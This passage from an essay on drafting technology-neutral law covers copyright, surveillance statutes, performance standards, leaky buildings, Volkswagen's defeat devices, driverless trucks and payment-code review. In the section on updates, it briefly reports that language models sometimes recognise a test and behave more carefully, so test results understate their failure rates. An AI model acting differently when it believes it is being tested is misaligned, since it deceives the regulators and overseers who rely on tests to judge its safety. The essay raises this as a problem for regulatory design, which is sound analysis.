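- Penumbra. Broad words have a wide zone of doubt around them, and a Congress that believes its law is future-proof leaves companies to fight over that zone in court.
- Perspective. Napster, Aimster and Grokster all let people download music without paying, but the courts found different grounds for liability, partly because the systems had different designs.
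- Pretence. Extending old rights to new businesses tends to protect the companies that already hold the rights.

Aereo, which streamed broadcast television over the internet, shows how odd the results can be. One large antenna would have been simpler, but Aereo assigned each viewer a tiny antenna and made a separate copy of each programme for each viewer so it could argue that every transmission was private. The Supreme Court ruled against Aereo in 2014 because it closely resembled a cable company. Aereo then applied for the copyright licence that cable companies get, but the Copyright Office refused, and Aereo went bankrupt.

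Greenberg would replace the open-ended rights with categories of technology. An agency would decide whether a new product belonged in one, and most products that didn't would be subject to a compulsory licence fee. Linford accepts much of the criticism but objects that this would replace one unclear boundary with many. He also denies that the neutrality is a pretence, since Congress meant to cover new technology and had the power to do so. He seems right on both points. A list of the kinds of software that count as a "driver" would soon have unclear boundaries too.

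### Making lawmakers look again

Paul Ohm's *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010) defends laws that name specific technologies because they go out of date. When the technology changes, legislators have to decide again how much power the police should have. A neutral law automatically extends that power to new tools, even if they reveal far more than the old ones.

American law on pen registers illustrates the risk. A pen register records the numbers a telephone dials. Under a 1986 act, the police could get a court order for one by certifying that the information was relevant to an investigation, which is much easier than getting a search warrant. In October 2001 Congress extended the definition from numbers dialled on a telephone line to "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information". The same low standard then applied to the internet, although a list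 of internet addresses can show what somebody reads as well as whom they contact.

But outdated wording doesn't always force a review. The 1986 act also required a warrant for emails that a provider had stored for up to 180 days, but not for older ones. Few people left messages on a server for long at the time. Email habits then changed completely, but Congress didn't pass a general update. In April, Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026) still found parts of the act decades out of date. Cooper (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from Ohm in *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence* and calls for technology-neutral rules.

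The police got their amendment six weeks after the September 11 attacks, while email users waited decades. Legislators seem to review old wording mainly when it frustrates someone they want to help. An expiry date is a more dependable prompt because nobody powerful has to complain first. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has one, and Reason's *Congress Should Be in No Rush To Renew FISA's Section 702* (2026) quotes a campaigner who would let the section lapse unless Congress adds a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' communications.

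Rules that assume a human also tend to get attention when they get in someone's way. The warning triangle rule was noticed because it frustrated Aurora, but a fine that can't be imposed on anyone can remain law for years.

### Stretching an old rule or writing a new one

Bennett Moses identifies four ways in which technical change unsettles law:

- New conduct may need its own rules. Nobody needed traffic law before there were vehicles.
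- Existing words may become uncertain. In vitro fertilisation made it possible for one woman to provide the egg and another to give birth, so a law about a child's "mother" could mean either.
- A rule may catch too much or too little. A ban on vehicles in a park would cover a silent car that bounces harmlessly off people, but might miss a noisy one that hovers above the grass.
- The reason for a rule may disappear. An 1872 California law presumed that a husband who lived with his wife and was not impotent was the father of her child. Blood tests later gave courts better evidence, and California changed the rule in 1980.

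Software, a passenger and a company may now each do part of what the driver did, so the word "driver" may no longer identify one person. Fertility treatment created the same problem for the word "mother", because one woman can provide the egg and another can give birth.

Bennett Moses doubts that drafting alone can solve such problems, because nobody can foresee which words new technology will make ambiguous. She relies on agencies to update detailed rules and on judges to interpret laws according to their purpose. She expected agencies to settle ambiguous statutes under the *Chevron* doctrine, which required courts to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, which weakens this part of her argument in the United States and makes it riskier for Congress to leave a word like "officer" for an agency to define.

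*Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) describes three legal responses to a new technology: extend existing law, create new law, or reassess the whole regime. It also separates doubts about how a rule applies from doubts about what the rule should be and which institution should decide. That distinction is a good guide to when stretching a word is legitimate. NHTSA's 2016 reading of "driver" to include Google's software was mostly about application, since few people care whether a foot or a computer releases the transmission from "park". Reading "officer" in a benefits law to include software would also settle whether a machine should be allowed to refuse someone benefits. People disagree about that, so the change calls for new law and open debate.

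### Neutral between machines, but still assuming a person

Bennett Moses rewrites a braking rule several times to make it more neutral. The first version requires every vehicle to have an anti-lock braking system. The next requires every vehicle to stop within a set distance on a wet road, which allows other kinds of brakes. A still more general version requires tests to show that the vehicle will have no harmful collision with an object that "becomes visible to a driver" at a set distance. A car with poor brakes could pass those tests if it had excellent radar.

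The collision rule is the most general of the three, yet it is the only one that mentions a driver. She tests it against flying cars and the teleporters in *Star Trek*, but not against a car that drives itself. She would have caught the mistake by following her own advice to drafters, which is to avoid or define words that are "only contingently synonymous" with what they mean. Such words pick out the right thing only because of how the world happens to be, as "driver" did in 2007 for whatever controls the vehicle.

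The copyright clause has a similar gap. It covers media "now known or later developed", but it protects "original works of authorship", and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) a federal appeals court in Washington held that the author must be human. The judges noted that other provisions, such as those that tie the length of copyright to the author's life, make little sense for a machine.

The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system is a more successful example of neutral drafting. It covers any machine-based system that can work with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence its surroundings, whether or not it adapts after deployment. The act never defines "agent", but Nannini and colleagues show that an AI agent meets every element of the definition. It works with some autonomy, adjusts its plan to what happens, and can affect its surroundings by sending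 an email or moving money. In early 2026 the EU's AI Office had still published no guidance specific to agents, so companies knew that the act applied to agents but not always how.

Technology neutrality worked less well in the rest of the act. The original proposal regulated particular uses of AI, such as recruitment, and had no rules for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT. Legislators added special rules for these models, with stricter duties for those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. France, Germany and Italy initially objected that the special rules violated technology neutrality. Ojanen concludes that they made the law more durable by covering systems that it would otherwise have missed. The threshold will quickly become outdated, but the European Commission can change it without a new act.

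The act's definition of an AI system is neutral only about which machines it covers. Article 14 calls for oversight by "natural persons", so an agent that monitors another agent is an AI system under the act but can't be its human overseer, which is evidently what the drafters wanted. A good definition of the machines a rule covers doesn't settle whether a machine may do the human's part.

### "The entity shall ensure"

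A drafter can make a rule neutral between people and machines by naming an organisation and letting it choose who or what does the work. Three versions of a clause in an imaginary benefits law show how much a small change of wording can matter.

| Wording | Who answers for it | Can software do the review alone? |
|---|---|---|
| "An officer shall review each claim before refusing it." | The officer | No |
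| "The agency shall review each claim before refusing it." | The agency | Probably |
| "The agency shall ensure that an officer reviews each claim before refusing it." | The agency | No |

The middle version places the duty on a body that can pay compensation and correct its systems, and it lets the agency adopt better software without asking for an exemption. It would also improve the warning triangle rule, because the trucking company would have to ensure a timely warning whether or not the truck had a driver.

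In the benefits law, though, the middle version removes the claimant's human reviewer by changing "officer" to "agency", which looks like a tidying edit. A legislator may reasonably think that nothing has changed, because the agency has always acted through its officers. So nobody has to argue that software refuses claims fairly, and people who would disagree don't know there is anything to oppose.

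Removing the word "human" or "doctor" from a rule can matter even where human review has become a formality. The lawsuit over Cigna's 1.2-second reviews has survived partly because the company's own requirements called for a human doctor. If those requirements had called only for review by Cigna, the patients would have had a weaker case.

Keeping a term that assumes a human can remove a protection, just as replacing it can. A duty on "the driver" to stop for a school bus may lapse when there is no driver, though children still need the protection. The choice of wording should therefore depend on what the clause does. If a rule gives an organisation power over people, the drafter should normally name the human who must exercise it. A duty to protect the public should normally bind whoever operates the system, whether or not a person is involved.

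The reason is similar to Ohm's. An agency that wants software to refuse benefits has lawyers and access to ministers, so it can reasonably be expected to argue for the change in public. Pedestrians would struggle to notice that a duty owed to them has lapsed, and would find it even harder to have it restored.

The main objection to requiring a human is that it slows down decisions people want quickly. If an officer must review every claim, people who plainly qualify have to wait too. The clause can avoid much of this delay by requiring a person only for refusals. California took roughly this approach to health insurance in a 2024 law, SB 1120, under which only a licensed doctor or another qualified professional may refuse, delay or cut care as medically unnecessary. Software may still help to approve care. This approach is imperfect because a wrong approval can also do harm, for example by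 funding a dangerous treatment, but it reserves reviewers' limited time for the decisions where the person affected most needs it.

Some protective duties also lose their effect when they are rewritten in technology-neutral terms. If a law requires a company to "ensure appropriate assistance" after a crash, the company may decide that a telephone call is appropriate. The old duty on the driver was no more precise, but the driver was at the scene and could help in person. A neutral duty therefore has to specify what help the injured person should get and how soon.

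With little extra work, legislatures could make it less likely that a bill removes a human safeguard unnoticed. The notes that accompany a bill could list every place where it replaces a person with an organisation and explain what the person was there to do. To write these notes, drafters could ask a question that Bennett Moses suggests: does the rule achieve its purpose partly because some technology did not exist when the legislature passed it? The answer is yes for a power to demand bank records after an officer's review, because only the time each review took limited the number of demands.

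## Writing rules that set a required result

If a technology-neutral rule requires only that a trucking company "ensure a timely warning", the company has to guess how early the warning must come, and an inspector has to guess how to check it. A performance standard avoids this by requiring a measurable result, such as a warning that approaching motorists can see from 500 feet away.

The main alternatives to a performance standard are a design standard, such as a duty to carry three reflective triangles, and a management-based rule, which requires a firm to analyse its own risks, plan for them and show that it follows the plan. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) links each kind of rule to a stage of a firm's work. Management-based rules govern how the firm plans, design standards (which the paper calls technology-based) govern what it does, and performance standards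 govern what its work produces.

### One hazard under three kinds of rule

The table applies the three kinds of rule to salmonella in cooked chicken. The rules are simplified, but the management-based one resembles HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points), which the US Department of Agriculture adopted for meat and poultry plants in 1996.

| | Design standard | Performance standard | Management-based rule |
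|---|---|---|---|
| What the factory must do | Cook every piece in an approved oven for a set time | Keep salmonella below a set share of samples | Identify where bacteria could survive, set a limit at each point, monitor it and correct failures |
| What an inspector checks | The oven and the timer | The finished chicken | The plan, the records and whether staff follow them |
| Who must know how to kill salmonella | The regulator | The factory | The factory |
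| How it can fail | The factory starts selling thicker pieces, which need longer | Contamination is too rare or patchy for samples to find | The plan overlooks a hazard, or staff ignore the plan |

Many rules combine a prescribed design with a required result. US passenger trains, for example, must have carriages whose ends crumple in a crash, and the regulator also sets how much of the impact those ends must absorb. A regulator can also prescribe a design but let firms depart from it if they prove that their own method works as well. The exemption for truck beacons worked this way.

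### When a required result works

*Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) summarises a 2002 Harvard workshop where researchers and officials from a dozen US agencies discussed performance standards. Several participants thought performance standards were better than design standards in the vast majority of situations, but nobody could name a systematic study that compared the two. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead searched the literature and asked colleagues, and they found none either. In 2017 Coglianese still described the case for performance standards as largely theoretical (*The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*).

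Three conditions for a workable performance standard emerge from this literature:

- Somebody can measure the result. A railway can easily tell whether plants grow within three feet of the track. It is harder to tell whether they have become "a fire hazard", and the railway and the inspector may disagree.
- The result depends mainly on the firm. A factory controls what it discharges into a river, but the quality of the river's water also depends on every other factory and farm along it.
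- Checking is affordable. A monitor in a chimney can measure emissions continuously. Nobody can measure a nuclear plant's meltdown rate that way, so regulators have to rely on predictions from computer models.

One workshop participant warned that predictions can also involve "legitimate self-delusion", in which a firm sincerely interprets its model in a way that makes its own plans look safe. As the models become more complex, fewer outsiders can contradict the firm.

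A measurable result can also be too narrow. *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (Coglianese, The Regulatory Review, 2017) gives the example of child-resistant medicine bottles. The first US standard tested only whether children could open them. Adults struggled too, and some left the bottles open, which made poisoning more likely. Regulators later required that adults be able to open them. A rule for an agent that blocks fraudulent payments similarly needs to limit both the fraud it misses and the legitimate payments it blocks, because the agent could stop all fraud by blocking every payment.

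### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules with a performance-based code on 1 January 1993. Layton explains in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the government wanted more innovation and efficiency in construction. The code required roofs and outside walls to keep out water that could cause undue dampness or damage, and left builders to decide how.

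Many builders chose smooth, plaster-like cladding fixed close to the frame, often on houses with little or no roof overhang. Water entered through cracks and joints and could not easily drain or dry out. Many of the timber frames had no preservative treatment, and they rotted.

The required result was sensible, but nobody could measure it when a wall was finished, because a wall that will leak in five years looks much like a sound one when new. Local councils, and the private certifiers owners could hire instead, therefore had to predict from plans and inspections whether a new kind of wall would stay dry.

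They were also slow to learn from mistakes. Regulatory Toolkit's *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* attributes this to weak feedback from the local authorities that applied the code. It also finds that neither insurance nor the threat of lawsuits identified and priced the main causes of leaks. The political scientist Peter May, who studied the crisis in 2003, argued that the system had given builders flexibility without enough accountability for the results.

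*Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites a PricewaterhouseCoopers estimate that put the liability at NZ$11.3 billion. Other estimates went as high as NZ$33 billion, based on 110,000 homes at an average of NZ$300,000 each.

The crisis is a strong argument against unverified performance standards, but a weaker one for returning to prescriptive rules. In the late 1990s, the official guidance on meeting the code accepted untreated timber, so a builder could follow detailed instructions and still build a house that rotted. New Zealand replaced the system in 2004 with a more conservative but still performance-based one, according to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*.

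If a result takes years to appear, the rule also needs an earlier measurement. An inspector could spray a sample wall with water, or put moisture sensors inside it. Participants in the Harvard workshop similarly suggested tracking unplanned shutdowns at nuclear plants. These shutdowns are not dangerous in themselves, but a plant that has many of them may be at greater risk of an accident, and the regulator can step in before one happens.

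### Volkswagen's diesel cars

US emissions law set a precise limit and an official laboratory test. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise the test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is running on rollers, and to cut their emissions during it. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at more than 40 times the legal limit.

Volkswagen got away with this for nearly seven years, as Coglianese and Nash recount in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*. It was discovered after researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment in the cars to measure their exhaust during ordinary driving. The scandal led to a $14.7 billion judgment against the company.

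The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had reason to expect something like it. In 1998 it sued the leading makers of heavy truck engines, which had programmed their engines to meet emissions limits at the speeds and loads in the official test. On long motorway drives the engines switched to a setting that saved fuel and polluted more. They emitted more than a million extra tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. The manufacturers agreed to pay $83 million.

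The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* points out that the law already prohibited "defeat devices", which switch off emissions controls outside the test. That ban didn't prevent the cheating. Companies can commit fraud under any kind of rule, for example by installing a compulsory filter and then bypassing it. But when a rule relies on one predictable test, a company knows exactly when it has to comply.

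### Measuring at a pedal, a screen or an eye

A performance standard can leave the choice of technology open and still assume a human, because its measurements may depend on a person. The brake standard measured stopping distance from the moment force reached the pedal. The windshield wiper standard sets the percentage of certain areas of the glass that the wipers must clear, and it defines those areas by where a driver's eyes would be. A driverless car could clear those areas completely while mud covered its cameras.

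US meat inspectors used to rely on examining carcasses by sight and smell, a method known in the trade as "poke and sniff". Dangerous bacteria often have no visible sign or odour, so inspectors missed the hazard that mattered most. Replacing the inspector with a camera and an electronic nose would automate the method without fixing this problem. A laboratory test for bacteria was a better measurement.

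To repair such a rule, the drafter should first ask whether the person the measurement is based on performs the task or benefits from it. A driver looking through the windshield performs the task, so the new test should be whether the car detects a pedestrian in heavy rain. The test for a stopped truck's warning should still be what a human eye can see, because the approaching motorist benefits from the warning.

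The new measuring point should be as close to the rule's purpose as possible, but a drafter can go too far. Suppose a bank must show an employee an alert within 60 seconds of a suspicious payment. If an agent can freeze payments itself, nobody needs the alert. The rule could instead require the bank to:

1. send the freeze command within 60 seconds;
2. stop the payment before the money leaves the bank; or
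3. keep customers' total losses from fraud below a set amount.

The freeze command is easy to measure, but it might not work. Total losses are closest to the rule's purpose, but they also depend on how many criminals target the bank that year. Stopping the payment is probably the best result to require, because the bank controls it and its records show whether the payment was stopped.

### Which results an agent can be held to

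Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, accept performance tests for AI with a narrow, well-defined job. An AI-assisted braking system, for example, can take the same test as any other brakes. They think such tests are poorly suited to general-purpose AI because it has too many uses and its possible harms are too varied.

How easy it is to spot an agent's mistakes depends more on the task than on the model. Mistakes are usually obvious when a model pays invoices, but often aren't when the same model decides which customers look like money launderers.

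| Agent's task | Result to measure | When somebody can know it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying invoices | The right supplier receives the right amount | Within weeks | Some suppliers may not report overpayments |
| Citing cases in a legal brief | Each case exists and supports the point | Within hours | A lawyer has to judge the support |
| Writing software | The program passes tests that the agent has not seen, and works in use | At once for the tests; months for later faults | Tests cover only the faults that somebody thought of |
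| Renewing prescriptions | The drug does not harm the patient | Often months | Many patients are already ill, so the cause of harm is unclear |
| Reporting suspicious transactions | The reports catch launderers and spare honest customers | Often never | Nobody knows how many launderers the agent missed |
| Deciding benefit claims | The decision is correct in law | After an independent review | Reviewers disagree about hard cases |

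A performance standard could work well for the first two tasks. For software and prescriptions, it needs to be combined with other safeguards. For suspicious transactions, the bank could test the agent on invented laundering schemes, but this would measure only whether the agent catches schemes the bank has thought of. In benefit claims, the claimant may be entitled to a human decision even if the agent is very accurate.

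### How many runs show that failure is rare

Suppose a rule allows an invoice agent to send at most one payment in 1,000 to the wrong account. An agent with a true failure rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of no failures in n independent runs. The same formula applies when a human reviewer checks random samples.

The regulator wants enough runs that an agent with a failure rate at or above the limit would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect record. Setting that chance equal to 0.05 gives a failure rate p of about 3/n, where n is the number of runs. Under this "rule of three", n independent runs without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. With 3,000 runs, the bound is about 0.1%.

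The number of runs rises quickly as the permitted failure rate falls. The last column assumes that an expert needs ten minutes to check each run.

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed, with no failures | Checking time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 5,000 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 500,000 hours |

An agent that takes 2,000 actions a day could meet a limit of one mistake per 1,000 actions and still make nearly two mistakes a day.

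The test can also reject good agents. An agent that fails on average once in 10,000 runs is ten times better than the limit, yet it has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 3,000 runs. The regulator could instead allow up to one failure in about 4,750 runs. This test would still reject an agent at the limit 95% of the time, and the good agent would pass about 92% of the time. A rule that requires "no failures" because it sounds safer may mainly reject good products.

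Repeated attempts make the test too easy to pass. An agent exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of passing on any one attempt, but a company that tries 14 times has a better than even chance of passing at least once. The rule should therefore require companies to register each attempt before it starts and report all the results.

The runs must also be independent and resemble the agent's real work. If a company repeats 30 invoices 100 times each, it has 3,000 runs but has tested only 30 situations. If the agent always handles the same invoice in the same way, the results rule out only a failure rate above about 10% across situations. Fraudsters also don't choose invoices at random. Once one finds an invoice that fools the agent, they will send it again, so the agent's average failure rate is no longer a good guide to how often it will fail.

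### Updates, and agents that recognise a test

After an update, the 3,000 clean runs are only weak evidence about the agent in use. New instructions or access to new tools can also weaken that evidence, even if the model stays the same. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead describe an older version of this problem in fire safety, where a sprinkler system that suited a building's original use may not suit a later one.

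Requiring a full test after every update would be expensive and might discourage companies from fixing faults. A staged release costs less. If the agent pays 2,000 invoices a day, the company could give the new version 5% of them, or 100 a day, and leave the rest to the old version. If it checked the outcome of each of those 100, after 30 days it would have 3,000 results from real work. A company could install an urgent security fix sooner and do the checks afterwards.

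Assessing agents on real work also helps when they behave differently under test. Language models sometimes recognise a test, for example because the names look invented or the situation is too neat. An agent that does so may be more careful than usual, in which case its results will understate its failure rate. Volkswagen's defeat devices had a similar effect on emissions tests, but an agent could behave this way without anyone at the company intending it. A ban on defeat devices would be hard to apply if no employee had designed one.

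The West Virginia researchers' method should transfer well to AI agents. After an agent has finished its work, a regulator can choose a random sample to check and compare the failure rate with the test result. If an agent made no mistakes in 3,000 test runs but 12 in 3,000 real payments, the difference is very unlikely to be chance, and the regulator should stop relying on the test. Like any check made afterwards, this only suits tasks where a mistake is tolerable.

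### Regulating how a firm manages the risk

Coglianese and Lazer think management-based rules are most useful where results are hard to measure and firms differ widely or change quickly. Performance standards work better where results can be measured, and design standards work better where firms are similar and stable. Many AI agents produce results that are hard to measure, and the agents themselves differ widely or change quickly.

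Coglianese and Crum compare ways of regulating AI to guardrails and leashes. A guardrail works on a road whose route is known, but regulators can't know every route AI will take. For example, a ban on using race as a variable may fail to prevent discrimination if a model can learn much the same thing from postcodes. The ban may even stop the developer from checking for discrimination. They prefer a leash, which allows movement as long as somebody holds it.

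A firm would have to describe what its AI is for, list the ways it could fail, test for them, act on the results and keep checking after release. Regulators or outside auditors could inspect the records. The rules would be stricter where the danger is greater. Coglianese and Crum suggest asking first whether a human doing the same task would need regulation. They think an outside review of Uber's plans might have led to more testing at night and prevented the fatal crash in Arizona.

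There is some evidence that this approach works elsewhere. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found lower levels of toxic pollution in US states that required firms to plan for it, and fewer foodborne illnesses after HACCP rules took effect. Researchers could detect these effects because they could count pollution and illness afterwards. The evidence is therefore weaker for harms that nobody can count, where there are the fewest alternatives to management-based rules.

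A more demanding version is the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Its main advantage is that it can combine evidence about several safeguards. Suppose an invoice agent completes 3,000 runs without proposing a wrong payment, and a separate checking program catches all 60 wrong payments that testers plant. By the rule of three, the agent errs less than once in 1,000 runs and the checker misses fewer than one error in 20. If the two fail independently, fewer than one payment in 20,000 goes wrong. Showing that directly would take 60,000 error-free runs.

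The one-in-20,000 figure would be badly wrong if the agent and the checker shared a model and its weaknesses, so an auditor reviewing the safety case should first examine whether the two are independent.

### When firms write their own rules

The obvious objection to management-based rules is that firms will write plans they can easily follow. Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that firms may "go through the motions", and call for audits. Massachusetts trusted firms more. Its law on toxic chemicals requires large users to draw up plans for reducing their use, and a state-authorised planner must certify each plan, but firms don't have to carry the plans out.

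Safety cases can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people who prepared it assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. This is very close to the self-delusion that participants in the Harvard workshop worried about.

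Self-driving truck companies already publish scores for their own safety cases. PlusAI reported a "Safety Case Readiness" of 93.4% for the first half of 2026, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*. The score may help the company track its progress, but it doesn't measure how safely the truck drives, because the missing 6.6% could be a few signatures or the handling of icy roads.

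Audits address only part of the objection. An auditor can confirm that a firm followed its plan, but regulators choose management-based rules mostly when they can't measure the result, so the auditor may be unable to tell whether the plan was any good. The best remedy is to make the firm include predictions in its plan that could turn out to be wrong. For example, an auditor can check a plan that predicts fewer than five wrong payments a month and commits the firm to suspending the agent if there are more, whereas a promise of "robust monitoring" is almost impossible to prove wrong.

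Coglianese and Crum want continuous human oversight, but the testers who approved a coding agent's commands one by one missed most of the dangerous ones. A management-based rule that requires only "human oversight" could bring back empty compliance. A better rule would make a person responsible for the limits, the tests and the decision to suspend the agent, and leave routine checks to whatever catches the most errors.

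### A performance standard for driving software

The US government is trying to write performance standards for automated vehicles, one kind of AI agent. In 2026 NHTSA announced a partnership with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, an affiliate of the engineering standards body SAE. Their consortium, A2SCEND, has $5 million over three years to gather data and speed up development of the first such standards. NHTSA wants the work to lead to a single national standard in place of differing state rules.

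NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) asked the public how to objectively define and assess the safety of driving software. As a next step, NHTSA planned to seek comments, starting in October 2026, on tests of "behavioral competencies" (the particular things a car must be able to do) and on measurements that would predict and track safety for each one.

Testing particular skills is sensible because deaths, the most important result, are too rare to measure before a car goes on sale. In 2024 US roads had about 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. By the rule of three, showing that a new system is no worse would take about 250 million miles without a death, and an update could make some of that evidence obsolete. Testing whether a car stops for a school bus takes minutes. Regulators can still use crash rates once the car is on sale to check whether the tests measured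 the right skills.

The hardest problem will be that the law requires objective tests. Auto Innovators (2025), the carmakers' association, wants an objective standard that manufacturers can use to certify their own vehicles. The simplest objective test is a fixed one, such as a scene in which a dummy steps out from behind the same parked van at the same speed every time. This is fair and repeatable, but developers could train their software on that exact scene, and passing would then be weak evidence that the car stops for real children.

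NHTSA could publish the range of possible speeds, distances, weather and obstacles, then draw the actual tests at random. Every manufacturer would face the same odds, and a company could prepare only by making its software good across the whole range. The agency would have to persuade a court that a random draw is objective, and manufacturers would have to accept that a car that passed one draw might fail the next. Running more tests would make such inconsistent results rarer but would cost more.

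Until a standard exists, NHTSA is updating its technical guidance for developers for the first time since 2017. The new guidance covers safety management systems, remote assistance and what a car should do after a crash. This is a management-based approach, but companies do not have to follow the guidance.

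## Drafting a replacement rule, with worked examples

Besides stating the required result, the drafter must decide who must achieve it, when software may take over from a person, and what happens if the software performs worse than the person. Seven clauses deal with these questions. Lawmakers and regulators have tried most of these clauses separately, but combining them in one rule is a proposal.

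1. Purpose. State in one sentence whom the rule protects and from what. Someone will eventually have to apply the rule to a machine that nobody foresaw. Article 14 of the EU AI Act has a clause like this.
2. Responsible entity. Name the organisation that answers for the task, so that the duty survives when nobody fills the human role. The UK has done this for self-driving vehicles.
3. Human default. Keep the old human duty in force until the regulator approves a substitute. The company that wants the change then has to prove its case. Exemptions already work this way.
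4. Evidence. Describe the test that a substitute must pass. The trucking exemption law asks only whether safety would likely be as good, so Aurora had to guess which studies would satisfy FMCSA.
5. Reserved decisions. List what a person must decide however accurate the software is. If the list is empty, write "none", so that everyone can see that the drafter considered it. California's rule on refusing health care is a working example.
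6. Reporting. Require the figures that would reveal a failing substitute, including how often the company used it. FMCSA's beacon exemption has a reporting duty.
7. Review or expiry. End the permission for the substitute on a set date unless the regulator has published an evaluation. Expiry dates are common, but published evaluations are much less so.

### The warning triangles

Section 392.22 contains a good statement of purpose, but only in a clause about bends and hilltops, which requires the driver to place a device far enough back to give "ample warning to other users of the highway". The redraft applies that purpose everywhere and quantifies "ample". American road designers assume that a driver at 65 miles an hour needs 645 feet to notice a hazard and stop, allowing 2.5 seconds to react.

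| | Current rule | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Implied | Approaching drivers must have time to stop or change lanes |
| Responsible entity | The driver | The trucking company must ensure the warning |
| Human default | The driver puts out triangles or fusees within ten minutes | The same, unless the company uses an approved substitute |
| Evidence | None; the company must seek an exemption | In trials with triangles, the substitute and no device, drivers recognise the stopped truck in time to stop (from 645 feet at 65 mph), by day and night |
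| Hidden trucks | The driver places a device 100 to 500 feet away, towards the bend or hill | The truck avoids stopping there if it safely can; otherwise the company alerts the police and gets triangles on the road within 30 minutes |
| Reserved decisions | Not addressed | None during the stop; an FMCSA official approves each type of device |
| Reporting | None | Stops, time until the warning starts, failures, and crashes near stopped trucks |
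| Expiry | None | Approval of a device ends after five years without a published evaluation |
| Impossible compliance? | Yes, if nobody is aboard | Not on open road; still possible on remote roads with blind bends |
| Empty compliance? | Yes, if the driver puts triangles where they give little warning | Less likely, because the company must test and report |
| Missing addressee? | Yes, if nobody is aboard | No |

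A general trucking regulation already makes companies responsible for getting their drivers to obey the rules. But when the cab is empty, there is no driver to obey them, so the redraft puts the duty directly on the company.

The 30-minute limit is the weakest part of the redraft. A human driver has ten minutes, and a truck just beyond a blind bend may need a warning sooner than that. A shorter limit would be safer, but it would bar driverless trucks from long stretches of road where the company has no staff or contractors close by. A known limit does at least let the company plan its routes.

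The reporting clause draws on the current exemption. Cruz notes that companies must report certain accidents that happened when the beacons were on or should have been on. Without the second condition, the accident figures would omit accidents that happened when a beacon had failed to start.

FMCSA's planned experiment could improve the evidence clause. The agency expects it to provide baseline data for judging alternative devices (CCJ, *FMCSA offers details on new warning-device study plans*). The experiment will also test whether warning devices make a meaningful difference at all (FreightWaves, *FMCSA to gauge value of truck roadside warning devices*). If they don't, FMCSA should consider dropping the duty to use them for every truck instead of designing an elaborate substitute.

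The *AMERICA DRIVES Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would fix the triangle rule in one sentence. The regulations would apply "as if to include cab-mounted warning beacons as a permissible warning device", as the 2023 application proposed. This fix is quick, and Congress would not have to prove that beacons work. But FMCSA rejected that application partly because it covered almost any configuration of lights. The bill would also leave the duty with the driver, so if the beacons failed on a truck with no one aboard, it would again be unclear who had broken the rule.

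A rule that names a device also helps only the companies that want to use it. PolicyRisk's *Autonomous Trucks Seek Exemption for High-Tech Breakdown Alerts* reports that another applicant has asked FMCSA to let driverless trucks display LED messages such as "MOVE OVER". Lists of equipment go out of date too. In February 2026 FMCSA published a rule removing liquid-burning flares from the permitted warning devices because it believed nobody still used them.

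### Code review for payment software

Businesses that handle payment cards must follow a private security standard, which card companies enforce through contracts. Under Requirement 6.2.3 of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), a business must review its custom software for security flaws before release. Under Requirement 6.2.3.1, the reviewer must know secure coding and must not be the code's author, and management must approve the change.

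Requirement 6.2.3.1, which separates the author of a change from its reviewer, applies only "if manual code reviews are performed", and 6.2.3 expressly allows automated reviews. The standard therefore does not require a person to read all the code, and at some firms agents now write most of it. A company could have one agent write a change and a second copy of the same agent review it. Requirement 6.5.1 still calls for documented approval of changes by authorised parties.

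So the standard is too loose for agents. It requires human reviewers to be independent but doesn't require this of software, even though two copies of a model may well miss the same flaw.

Companies that keep human reviewers must also decide who the "originating code author" is. The programmer who requested the code may review it if the agent counts as the author, but if the programmer does, a colleague must review it. In the PCI Security Standards Council's *The AI Exchange*, the security firm Atsec says that AI tools may not be authors and that the human author is always responsible, but this is the firm's internal policy, not a ruling on 6.2.3.1. The safest wording bars both the agent and the person who requested the code from reviewing it, because a programmer who has misunderstood the task will probably not notice that the agent made the same mistake.

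The amount of human review also has to be manageable. If a payment company makes 400 changes a day and each review takes ten minutes, the reviews take about 67 hours a day. That would require more than eight full-time reviewers, not counting the time managers spend on approvals. According to the council's guidance, code review is tiring and works best in small amounts.

The standard already has a version of the human default and the evidence clause. Under its "customized approach", a company can replace a prescribed control with its own if the replacement meets the stated objective and an assessor tests it. The objective of 6.2.3.1 is a review process that nobody can bypass and that is "effective at discovering security vulnerabilities", and the redraft defines "effective".

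| | Current requirement | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Manual reviews that find flaws and that nobody can bypass | The same for all reviews |
| Responsible entity | The company | The company, which names a release manager |
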